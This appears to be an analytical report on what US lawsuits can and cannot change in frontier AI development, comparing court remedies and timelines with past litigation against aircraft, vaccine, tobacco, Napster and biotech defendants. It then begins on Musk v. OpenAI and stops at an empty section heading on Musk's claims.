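# What lawsuits can and cannot change in frontier AI development

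## What courts can order and what frontier AI development depends on

Lawsuits against artificial intelligence companies have multiplied in the United States since chatbots and image generators reached the general public in 2022. Authors, publishers, users, bereaved families, investors, rival firms and state governments have all sued, mostly under laws that long predate these systems. Some of the suits target the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build these models at very high cost, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). How far a lawsuit can change their work depends on what they need to build a model and on what a judge can order.

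### What a developer needs

Building a frontier model takes computing power, supplied by many thousands of specialized chips that run for weeks or months while a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers. It also takes data, chiefly text, images and computer code, much of it under copyright, and researchers and engineers, who are scarce and move between rival firms. All of this costs money long before a model earns any, so developers depend on outside capital. Finally, developers must be free to release the models they train. A company can train a model without releasing it to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, citing the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities.

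Of the things frontier AI development depends on, data is the most exposed to lawsuits, because anyone who owns the copyright in a training text has a possible claim. Computing power is less exposed if the developer bought its chips lawfully, although neighbors may sue over a data center's noise or emissions. Capital is at risk indirectly, because investors guess what a case will cost when they decide whether to fund a developer.

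This report assesses every case below by its effect on five outcomes. The first is which models companies build, including whether a model exists at all, what data goes into it, and what abilities it has. The second is funding, meaning who pays for development and on what terms. The third is speed, the rate at which the most capable models improve. The fourth is governance, meaning who controls a company and what duties, including safety duties, bind the people who run it. The fifth is the distribution of economic value, or who ends up with the money.

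One of these outcomes can change without the others. A company might pay authors a large sum and still train its next model on schedule, which would change the distribution of value but not the speed of development. A change that follows a lawsuit may also not have been caused by it. Sometimes a judge ordered the change, sometimes the company gave in to pressure, and sometimes the company had other reasons and would have acted anyway.

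### The tools of a court

The remedy a court gives a winning plaintiff is usually damages, money that compensates for a loss. In US copyright cases, many owners can instead choose statutory damages, an amount per work within a range set by statute, without proving actual loss. The amount for one book is small, but the total becomes large in a class action, where a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim and the court multiplies the amount by the number of works.

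In disgorgement, a court orders the defendant to give up profits it made through unlawful conduct, even if the plaintiff lost less. This remedy may recover little from a frontier developer, because the company may have large revenue but no profit, and the plaintiff must still connect some of the money to the unlawful conduct.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys can be punished for contempt of court. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is still open, and a permanent one comes with the final judgment. Either can be broad or narrow. A judge could in principle forbid a company to offer a model, or just require it to delete certain files, warn its users or check their ages. The mildest remedy is a declaration of rights, which states the parties' legal rights without ordering anyone to act.

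Parties may also settle, and then no court decides who was right. A settlement can include terms that no judge would have imposed, such as a license for future use, but it sets no precedent. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024, Columbia Science and Technology Law Review) lists the motives to settle among the features of litigation that can open up or close off later regulation.

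Discovery can matter as much as a remedy. In this stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. The material goes first to the opponent, often under a protective order that forbids publication. The public sees only what the parties later attach to their motions, what judges quote and what witnesses repeat at trial. Even this limited information is valuable because developers disclose little about their training data and internal decisions, and Solow-Niederman counts it among the benefits of suing AI companies. If the parties settle early, most of it never becomes public.

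### Two tests for an injunction

Damages may make a model more expensive, but an injunction can stop its training or release. The Supreme Court has made such injunctions hard to get.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships tips in its favor, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable when no alternative remedy would be adequate. The alternative is usually money, according to *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017).

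In *Winter*, environmental groups argued that the US Navy's sonar training off southern California injured whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement beforehand. The trial judge first banned sonar from the exercises. An appeals court found the ban too broad, and the judge replaced it with six restrictions. The Navy challenged two of these, which required it to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal appeared within 2,200 yards of a vessel and to reduce power in certain sea conditions. The US Supreme Court set both aside. The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm because the plaintiffs' case was strong, but the majority required that harm be likely. Justice Ginsburg's dissent defended a sliding scale, on which a very strong claim can make up for less certain harm.

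The majority reasoned that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed any irreparable harm, even if that harm was likely, so the stricter standard did not decide the case. The majority also pointed out that the plaintiffs' legal claim was that the Navy had to write an impact statement, which a court could order without restricting the Navy's use of sonar.

That second point makes it harder to persuade a court to halt AI development. A plaintiff who complains that a developer copied books without permission, or failed to warn users of a danger, will have to explain why the court should stop a training run when the developer could pay for the books or write the warning. The balancing of hardships can also work against the plaintiff, since a developer can point to every business and public agency that relies on its models. However, the justices gave special deference to the professional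 judgment of senior naval officers, which a private company cannot claim for its own executives. The environmental groups also kept four of the six restrictions, because the Navy chose not to fight them.

A plaintiff that has won its case must pass a similar test to get a permanent injunction. In *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because the patent's owner was willing to license its patents and did not use them commercially. The appeals court reversed, applying a general rule that courts should grant an injunction after finding infringement except in unusual cases. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. It held that the plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money damages cannot adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardships justifies an order,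 and that the order would not harm the public interest. The Court noted that it had long refused to make injunctions automatic in copyright cases as well, so the same reasoning applies to the copyright suits over training data.

All the justices agreed on the test, but they differed on how often a patent owner should pass it. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two colleagues, wrote that since at least the early nineteenth century courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of cases where they found patent infringement, because money is a poor substitute for the right to keep others out. Justice Kennedy, joined by three, replied that some firms now used the threat of an injunction as "a bargaining tool to charge exorbitant fees". He thought damages may well be enough where the invention is only a small component of a product. One novel among millions of training texts looks much like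 Kennedy's small component. But an author who would refuse a license at any price has a grievance closer to the one Roberts described, because money would not remedy it.

Judges have further reasons for caution early in a case. No jury has heard a witness, and the judge knows the facts mainly from written statements that each side prepared. A shutdown would hurt employees and customers who did nothing wrong, and a company that loses them for a year may not get them back even if it wins. Federal procedure therefore normally makes a private plaintiff post security against the losses that a mistaken injunction would cause. Judges decide the amount and sometimes ask for very little, but most authors or nonprofit groups could not afford a realistic amount for a frontier developer. A narrow order avoids much of this difficulty, so a judge who is inclined to act before trial will usually look for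 one.

### From complaint to appeal

A civil suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations and the remedies it wants. The defendant commonly responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the case should go no further even if every allegation is true. For example, it may argue that the plaintiff lacks standing because the plaintiff has not suffered the kind of injury that entitles a person to sue. If the complaint survives, discovery follows. In a proposed class action, the judge must also decide whether the members' claims are similar enough to proceed together. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling by the judge without trial when the material facts are not genuinely disputed. Any remaining claims go to trial, and the losing side may appeal.

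In the year to June 30, 2026, the median civil case in the federal trial courts took 6.9 months from filing to its end, according to the U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). That figure is low because it includes cases that the parties dropped or settled early or that a judge quickly dismissed. Among cases that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months. The local figures below are medians in months for the same year. They come from the U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* (2026), the tables for other circuits that follow it, and the U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in the Northern California district.

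| Trial court | Filing to end of case | Filing to trial | Appeals court above it | Notice of appeal to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 7.0 | 29.9 | Ninth Circuit | 11.5 |
| Southern New York | 6.3 | 38.4 | Second Circuit | 15.9 |
| Delaware | 9.3 | 43.6 | Third Circuit | 9.3 |

A lawsuit that goes through trial and appeal takes roughly three and a half years in Northern California and four and a half in Southern New York, estimated by adding the wait for trial to the length of an appeal. Large cases with many parties can take longer. Nationally, 26.2 percent of pending civil cases were more than three years old.

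Very few suits reach trial. The U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025) shows that 1,462 of the 355,243 cases that closed in the year to September 30, 2025, ended during trial. Excluding Northern Florida, which had 148,428 of the closed cases, the share was 0.7 percent. In Northern California, 32 of 6,017 cases ended during trial, and almost half closed without any court action. The remedy sought also affects the wait for trial. The U.S. Courts' *Time Intervals from Filing Date to Beginning Date for Completed Civil Trials* (2025) gives a median of 37.0 months from filing to the start of a jury trial and 28.6 months for a trial before a judge. Suits that seek an injunction and no damages are usually tried before a judge.

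Developers replace their models much faster than this. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tracks the models that set records on its capabilities index. OpenAI's o1 set a record in December 2024, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 about two weeks later. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and within little more than a year had released GPT-5 and later versions up to GPT-5.5. A plaintiff who sued over GPT-4.1 on its release date, and whose case moved at the national median pace, would reach trial in February 2028.

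By the time a court reaches a final judgment about a particular model, the developer will therefore probably have replaced it several times, and some critics conclude that delay by itself favors developers. That argument is weaker when the dispute is about something that persists from one model to the next, such as how a company acquires data or its legal structure. A developer may also change its conduct early because it expects to be held liable, which lawyers call deterrence.

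Preliminary relief is the only formal remedy fast enough for the release schedule, and it is also the hardest to justify. Even if a court grants it, an appeal can take up the available time. In *Winter*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on the preliminary order until November 2008, and the Navy's exercises ran through January 2009.

### Which AI disputes reach a federal judge

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) looks beyond the few famous cases that get much of the public attention. Yu and Hutson searched the government's archive of federal court opinions for those that mention artificial intelligence or machine learning in their first ten pages. The search ran to April 25, 2026, and found 727 opinions. A reader removed those in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559, the oldest from 2006. The researchers developed categories by hand on small batches of cases, used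 the language model GPT-5 to sort the rest, and checked a random sample of 50, on which agreement was high.

The opinions fall into seven areas of dispute. The largest, with 217 opinions, is the use of AI in legal proceedings, typically a court filing that someone wrote with a chatbot. These opinions have no bearing on the liability of AI companies. The other 342 concern intellectual property (135), consumer protection (86), data protection (43), harmful conduct such as negligence (38), discrimination and equity (22) and anti-competitive conduct (18). Corporations were the defendants in 265 of the 342.

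Few of these disputes are about frontier models. Generative AI, the broad class that includes chatbots and image generators, accounts for 44 opinions, 25 of them from 2025. The intellectual property opinions include disputes over patents on dashboard cameras and smart speakers, and a case in which Nuance Communications accused a former employee of breaking a non-compete agreement and disclosing secrets about radiology software. In 57 of the 135 intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another. Only 29 involved the kind of case familiar from the news, in which people sue a system's owner because their work was used to train it.

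Yu and Hutson then compare the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. About a quarter of the incidents (261) involve the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and no category of opinions clearly corresponds to them. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups make up 15 percent of the incidents and 4 percent of the opinions. Intellectual property is the subject of 135 opinions, but the nearest incident category contains only two incidents. Yu and Hutson conclude that outcomes in federal court depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms judges can recognize under existing statutes.

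The exact proportions deserve little weight. One person matched the two sets of categories, and a database of accidents is unlikely to include many copyright disputes. Opinions are also an imperfect sample of lawsuits. The archive omits state courts and cases that settle before a judge writes an opinion, and it may include several opinions from one long case.

The explanation for the mismatch is better supported than the numbers, because it rests on legal rules that anyone can check. Negligence law generally requires harm that has already happened, so people generally can't sue over a risk or a near miss. Many plaintiffs fail because they lack standing, the court lacks jurisdiction, or they agreed to private arbitration. Others fail because the defendant is immune. In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs claimed that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had promoted content linked to terrorist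 attacks. A federal appeals court rejected the claims under a statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post, without deciding whether the algorithm had caused harm.

Because of these obstacles, plaintiffs often sue over data collection, disclosures or marketing, where statutes offer a clearer claim or fixed damages, even when the harm that troubles them comes later and from something else. This partly explains why copyright has become such a common way to challenge AI developers. The same obstacles put suits about future dangers at a disadvantage from the start, even when the danger is grave.

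A small number of rulings may still shape an industry. Solow-Niederman argues that judges are already regulating AI case by case, though few people call it regulation. Their rulings settle who can seek redress, where and when, and what counts as an injury. According to the essay, this has some benefits, because a lawsuit can put a problem on the public agenda and may be the only practical option when a legislature is deadlocked. But the drawbacks are considerable. A judge decides on the facts of one dispute, which may be a poor guide to others. Similar suits are concentrated in a few districts, and older precedents can fit the new complaints badly. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, the judge dismissed the privacy claims against a maker of AI coding software because the plaintiffs had not identified the private information at stake. Artists and authors who fear for their livelihoods bring copyright claims,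 although copyright law was not designed to address lost work.

Whether courts regulate AI depends on the definition of regulation. Solow-Niederman uses a broad one from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, which counts any constraining effect, intended or not. Courts do regulate AI by that standard, since a company spends money and management time even on a suit it wins. Control over which models a company may build or release is much narrower. Yu and Hutson sorted litigation starting from a list of policy problems that included the safety and certification of AI systems, and they found no litigation in that category.

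## Earlier lawsuits that shrank, redirected or failed to stop an industry

Lawsuits over the safety of AI models are too recent to show how they affect the technology, but other industries have a longer record of litigation. Makers of small aircraft and childhood vaccines cut or ended production while facing many injury claims, although no court ordered them to stop. Judges issued orders against the music service Napster and against an early outdoor test of a genetically engineered bacterium. Cigarette companies continued selling cigarettes after agreeing to pay far more than any of these defendants.

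### Small aircraft

US manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. General aviation covers all civil flying outside the commercial airlines, from training flights to corporate jets. Cessna stopped making piston-engine aircraft in the mid-1980s and Piper was in bankruptcy by 1991, according to the aviation news service AIN (2024). Congress passed a law in response in 1994.

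The companies blamed product liability. A study for their trade association put the industry's claims and defense costs at $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. In 1987 Beech, Cessna and Piper said that liability cost them between $70,000 and $100,000 for each aircraft they built that year. The cost per aircraft could be that high, even though the average new single-engine aircraft still sold for under $112,000 in 1990, because the companies were also being sued over old aircraft. A light aircraft can fly for thirty years or more, and before 1994 no federal time limit stopped crash victims from suing over an old one, so claims continued when production fell. Spread over the 18,000 aircraft of 1978, $210 million is less than $12,000 each, but over the roughly 2,500 shipped in 1985 it is $84,000 each. Falling sales raised the liability cost of each new aircraft, which pushed up prices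 and reduced sales further.

Sources disagree about how much of the collapse liability explains. A chapter in the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) called it a major contributor to the near end of piston aircraft production and the main deterrent to rebuilding the industry. Kister, writing in a law journal after sales had begun to recover, still considered the cause unsettled. Six experts consulted by GAO agreed that liability had played a large part but gave the greatest weight to the price of new aircraft. They also cited recessions, fuel and maintenance costs, and a loss of interest in flying. One of the six came from the manufacturers' association, so the panel was unlikely to understate the burden of lawsuits. Buyers could choose from thousands of cheaper used aircraft, and the new ones offered few important improvements. From 1989 to 1992, owners registered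 more new single-engine aircraft built from kits than aircraft from the traditional factories.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 offers a partial test of how far liability suits had shrunk the light-aircraft industry. It bars most suits against the maker of an aircraft with 20 or fewer seats once 18 years have passed since delivery. One large manufacturer told GAO that it had about 900 open lawsuits in the early 1980s and about 80 after the act. Cessna reopened its piston production lines in 1996, and the industry's shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Aviation Consumer's *The World According to GARA* notes that Cessna alone had promised more than 2,000 piston aircraft a year before the act passed. Cessna shipped about 3,000 in the first five years. Aircraft prices rose faster than inflation. Some of the growth in sales also came from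 a strong economy and new schemes for sharing business aircraft. Liability probably drove the makers out sooner, and kept them out longer, than weak demand alone would have, but it does not explain why most of the market failed to return.

A frontier developer has one advantage over Cessna, which is that it can stop new harm from a model by retiring it. It loses that advantage if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

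### Childhood vaccines

Vaccine makers traditionally were not liable for unavoidable side effects if they had made the product correctly and warned the doctors who would use it. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) describes how two rulings by a federal appeals court unsettled that rule in the 1970s. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a child developed polio after a county clinic gave her an oral vaccine. The package carried a warning, but nobody at the clinic passed it on. The court held that Wyeth should have warned the parents itself or made sure that the health department did. *Givens v. Lederle* (1977) extended this duty to a vaccine given by a private pediatrician. Few courts had followed these decisions by 1985, but a cautious company lawyer could conclude that manufacturers would have to pay for injuries no matter what precautions they took.

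In 1976 the US government wanted to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, but the manufacturers could not buy liability insurance at a price they would accept and refused to carry the risk themselves. Congress passed a law that August under which injured people would sue the United States instead. More than 45 million people received the vaccine, and some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. By the end of 1983 the government had paid claimants over $73 million, less than $2 for each person vaccinated. That average cost was small enough to add to the price of a dose, but the makers could not price the chance of a few very large or unexpected awards. One claimant won about $324,000 on a biochemist's theory that several other courts had rejected, after the government's lawyer failed to object to the testimony in time.

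The next suits were over vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP), which parents blamed for seizures and developmental delays. DTP makers faced nine product liability suits from 1978 to 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three domestic makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

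Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Injured people must first bring their claim to a federal compensation program, which is funded by a tax on each dose. They do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the government pays unless it can show that something else caused it. Claimants who dislike the result may still sue the manufacturer, but the act blocks claims over unavoidable side effects. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the act bars every claim that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the program had by then awarded more than $1.8 billion in nearly 2,500 cases.

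Lederle cut its list price for DTP from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41 and credited the act, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. Even with the new $4.56 tax, a dose cost about an eighth less than before. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunized against polio and the DTP diseases by about a million. By these accounts, lawsuits had raised prices and reduced use.

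Manufacturers' departure has other explanations besides liability. The economists Danzon and Pereira studied exits from US vaccine markets and found evidence that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality contributed. The timing also suggests that liability was not the only cause. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026), an opinion article in favor of protecting manufacturers, reports 26 manufacturers in 1967, 17 in 1980 and eight in 1996. Much of the decline to 17 came before the DTP suits, and the decline to eight continued for years after the act. The act may well have kept Lederle in business, but it did not bring back the manufacturers that had left.

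The same article describes LYMErix, a Lyme disease vaccine that regulators approved in 1998 and that fell outside the compensation program. Some users claimed it had given them arthritis, and lawyers filed a class action on behalf of 121 people in 1999. A federal safety review in 2001 found no proof of danger, but the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine the next year. The 2003 settlement paid $1 million in legal fees and gave the claimants nothing. Sales had also been poor, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the withdrawal, but lawsuits make a poorly selling product easier to abandon, even when the scientific evidence favors the maker.

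### Cigarettes

In the mid-1990s state attorneys general sued the cigarette companies to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, had spent on smokers' illnesses. Individual smokers had nearly always lost their own suits against the companies, and the states' legal theory was largely untested. The parties settled before any jury reached a verdict.

Their first agreement, in June 1997, needed an act of Congress, partly because it would have limited future suits against the companies. The Congressional Budget Office (1998) thought enacting the deal could dramatically change how companies sold tobacco and how much people smoked. Congress could not agree on the terms, including the companies' immunity, and passed no legislation. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers and 46 states instead signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which needed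 no new federal law.

The companies promised these states $206 billion over the first 25 years, with payments continuing indefinitely after that. Four other states had already settled separately, for a total of about $246 billion. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, and they funded a foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, that campaigns against smoking. The agreement did not say how the states should spend the money, and the American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* notes that their spending choices varied widely.

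Payments under the tobacco settlement rise and fall with cigarette sales, so they work much like a tax on each pack, as the economists Viscusi and Hersch point out. Smokers therefore paid much of the bill. The major companies raised prices by more than $1.10 a pack from 1998 to 2000, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement*. In *The impact of the Master Settlement Agreement on cigarette consumption*, Sloan and Trogdon (2004) used a national sample from 1990 to 2002 to model people's decisions to smoke. They found that the settlements reduced smoking mainly by raising prices, with some evidence that other measures helped.

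Schlinger, a lawyer for the attorneys general's own association, credits the 1998 tobacco settlement with large reductions in smoking, particularly among the young. Its contribution is hard to measure because smoking was already declining. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 24 percent in 1998, before the settlement could have had any effect, and the figure has since fallen to about 11 percent. Viscusi and Hersch saw no evident shift in the industry's concentration, and found that much of the growth in marketing expenses went into price discounts, which partly offset the price increase from the settlement.

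In terms of the five outcomes, the settlement changed who received the money, imposed marketing rules on the companies and reduced sales somewhat, but it did not change the product. It also gave the states a reason to want the companies to survive, because a bankrupt manufacturer would stop paying.

### Napster

Napster, launched in 1999, was a free service that let people copy music from one another's computers, using a central index the company ran to show who had which song. Record companies sued for copyright infringement that December, and in July 2000 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Napster to stop helping users trade the companies' music. An appeals court suspended the order within days. In February 2001 it agreed that the record companies would probably win, but ruled that the order was too broad. The companies would have to identify their songs, and Napster would have to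 block them.

The narrower order closed the service anyway. Napster's filters missed files whose names users had misspelled or changed, and the company went offline in July 2001 while it worked on the filters. The judge told it to stay offline until they worked perfectly. The appeals court suspended that instruction too, but the free service never returned. Napster filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and another company bought the name for a paid service.

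File sharing continued after Napster shut down. Users moved to programs such as Kazaa and later BitTorrent, which did not depend on an index controlled by one company, so a court could not stop the sharing by ordering one company to shut its index down. The Supreme Court ruled in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) that companies are liable if they encourage users to infringe copyright. The ruling led several more businesses to close, but it could not remove software that people had already installed. The record companies also sued thousands of individual users but gave up that campaign in 2008.

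US revenue from recorded music fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s. Economists disagree about how much of the decline file sharing caused. *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (2007), by Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf, compared downloads with album sales, using German school holidays, when more files were available, to isolate the effect of downloads. It found an effect close to zero. Stan Liebowitz rejected that result and attributed most or all of the decline to copying. Paid streaming later restored the industry's revenue, which passed the 1999 figure in 2021, not adjusted for inflation.

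The Napster case shows that a preliminary injunction can close a company while its technology survives. The record companies gained time and leverage to negotiate licenses, but they did not get back the business they had before 1999.

### A field test of modified bacteria

The case that most closely resembles a suit against AI research was about an outdoor test of bacteria altered to reduce frost on plants. Certain bacteria on leaves make a protein around which ice forms. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for that protein and hoped the altered strain would crowd out the natural one. Because the university received federal money for genetic research, they needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for an outdoor test. The agency's advisers first supported the test 7 to 5, then 19 to 0 after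 the scientists cut the test sites from six to one.

Three environmental groups and two individuals, including the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued in September 1983 under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major actions. They had to prove only that NIH had not properly considered whether the bacterium was dangerous. On May 18, 1984, a week before the planned test, the trial judge blocked it and barred NIH from approving any other release of engineered organisms by institutions it funded.

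In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the California test. NIH had addressed the possible spread of the bacteria in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. It wrote that few bacteria would travel far or survive, but did not discuss what those few might do. The court treated the lack of a proper assessment as an irreparable injury in itself. But it vacated the broader ban, because NIH could still comply with the law by examining each experiment carefully. The order against the California test would last only until NIH had examined that test carefully.

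Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that the plaintiffs had raised no objection while NIH was considering the test. MacKinnon wrote that it would be a "national catastrophe" if such delays crippled genetic engineering. The majority was more concerned that an agency might approve a new technology before studying it.

The order applied to the university because it had accepted NIH's conditions along with its money. Private companies were harder to restrict, and that June the trial court refused to stop NIH from reviewing their proposals, the Pink Sheet reported. The Supreme Court has since made such orders harder to win. The *Winter* decision on Navy sonar concerned the same statute, and in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) the Court set aside a nationwide ban on planting engineered alfalfa, holding that a missing environmental study does not automatically justify an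 injunction.

In April 1987, a company called Advanced Genetic Sciences tested a similar bacterium by spraying it on a strawberry patch. Five days later Lindow planted treated potatoes, almost three years after the original date. The injunction accounts for only part of the delay. *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) also blamed confusion among federal agencies, opposition from people near the sites, and the company's own mistake of putting the bacteria on rooftop trees without permission. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the company $13,000 for that. The university postponed its own test again in August 1986 to settle a dispute with local residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Agrees to Delay Landmark Trial of Engineered Bacteria* (1986).

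The altered bacteria caused no apparent harm. UC ANR, the university's agricultural division, reports that they and a naturally occurring strain both reduced frost damage by an average of 80 percent. But the engineered product never reached the market, and growers later got a natural strain that researchers had found on a pear tree.

Other companies had also changed course. Some turned to older ways of producing mutations, which were cruder but largely free of regulation. Mycogen killed its engineered bacteria before spraying them, and its president told Baskin the regulatory climate was the reason. An executive at another firm said more than a handful of companies had stopped such research, although a quick survey by the industry's association was inconclusive. A year later, analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* said the controversy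 had scared off investors. Others thought the stock market crash of October 1987 had done much more damage.

The litigation and the protests around it delayed one line of research and made another more attractive, but they did not halt genetic engineering. Research on engineered crops continued, and farmers were planting them widely by the late 1990s.

### When lawsuits reduced output

Injury claims reduced output where manufacturers earned little on each sale and could not limit what they might owe. Lederle could not have covered a liability of 200 times its sales by charging slightly more. The cigarette companies could raise prices because many of their customers were addicted and the largest manufacturers had all accepted similar costs at the same time. Whether an industry shrinks therefore depends more on whether companies can pass the cost on to customers than on the total they owe.

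Insurance can turn a rare, large loss into a regular expense, but only if an insurer can estimate the loss. The swine flu vaccine makers stopped when insurers would not offer them coverage at an acceptable price. Uncertainty about how courts would rule contributed to this as much as any actual award.

The number of makers also matters. After two companies stopped making DTP vaccine, problems at one factory caused a national shortage. Napster's users, by contrast, had another free program within months. Frontier AI has few makers, as vaccines did, but a customer who loses one chatbot can switch to another the same day, so supply might fall very little if one developer left.

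A general danger is not enough to get a court order stopping an activity. The order in *Heckler* rested on NIH's failure to properly take a procedural step that the law required. Opponents of an AI model would need a similar failure, such as a missing permit or required assessment. A private company that trains a model on its own computers, without federal money or approval, is harder to challenge on these grounds than Lindow's university was. A data center that needs an environmental permit is easier to challenge, but an order against one site would affect only part of a developer's computing power and might just move the work elsewhere.

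### Immunity from the legislature

When lawsuits threatened supply, Congress protected the manufacturers, but sometimes slowly. It took months to protect the makers of swine flu vaccine in 1976. Aircraft manufacturers campaigned for almost a decade, and most of their market disappeared in that time. An industry may therefore suffer most of the damage before it wins protection.

Vaccine claimants received a fund and an easier standard of proof, while victims of crashes in old aircraft mostly lost the right to sue the manufacturer and received nothing in exchange. The 1986 act also relied on federal regulators approving every vaccine before sale. *Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety* (2013) explains that legal economists dispute whether such approval is enough without lawsuits. Steven Shavell has argued that lawsuits add an important layer of safety, while Tomas Philipson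 and colleagues consider them an unnecessary expense for companies that regulators already supervise. An industry whose products don't need approval before sale would have a weaker case for immunity.

Gun makers won legal protection without any comparable collapse in production. Starting in 1998, more than thirty cities and counties sued them over the costs of gun violence, borrowing from the states' campaign against tobacco. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits that blame a manufacturer or dealer for a crime someone else committed with a gun. People can still sue over a defective weapon, or if the company knowingly broke a law on sales or marketing. Families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims used the marketing exception to obtain a $73 million settlement from the gun maker Remington's insurers in 2022. In 2025 the Supreme Court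 unanimously ruled that the act barred a suit by Mexico.

Congress refused the cigarette companies a similar shield in 1998, even though they were rich and well connected. Nobody feared a shortage of cigarettes, and the companies' internal documents had already badly damaged their reputation. Vaccine makers could argue that children would go without vaccines, and aircraft makers could argue that jobs and exports would disappear. AI developers could make a similar argument about their customers, and it would be most persuasive after a judgment that threatened the service.

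Congress can also take away the protection from lawsuits that it has granted. In 2026 Senator Rand Paul proposed the End the Vaccine Carveout Act, which would let people who say a vaccine injured them sue the manufacturer without first going through the compensation program.

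## Musk v. OpenAI and the attorneys general: the fight over OpenAI's structure

The attorneys general of California and Delaware won more from OpenAI than Elon Musk did. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, spent almost two years in court trying to stop or undo its conversion into a more conventional company, and lost at trial. The attorneys general reviewed the same conversion and, without suing, obtained written commitments about who controls the company and how it makes safety decisions. State attorneys general had similarly won more from the cigarette companies than individual smokers ever had, without a verdict.

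### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted to control it. He proposed taking a majority stake or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

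OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit controlled it, and investors could earn profits only up to a cap, with the rest going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. In 2023 Musk founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company and run charitable projects in health care, education and science, but it would no longer control the business. Musk and the attorneys general were trying to prevent that loss of control.

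### Musk's claims and the refused injunction

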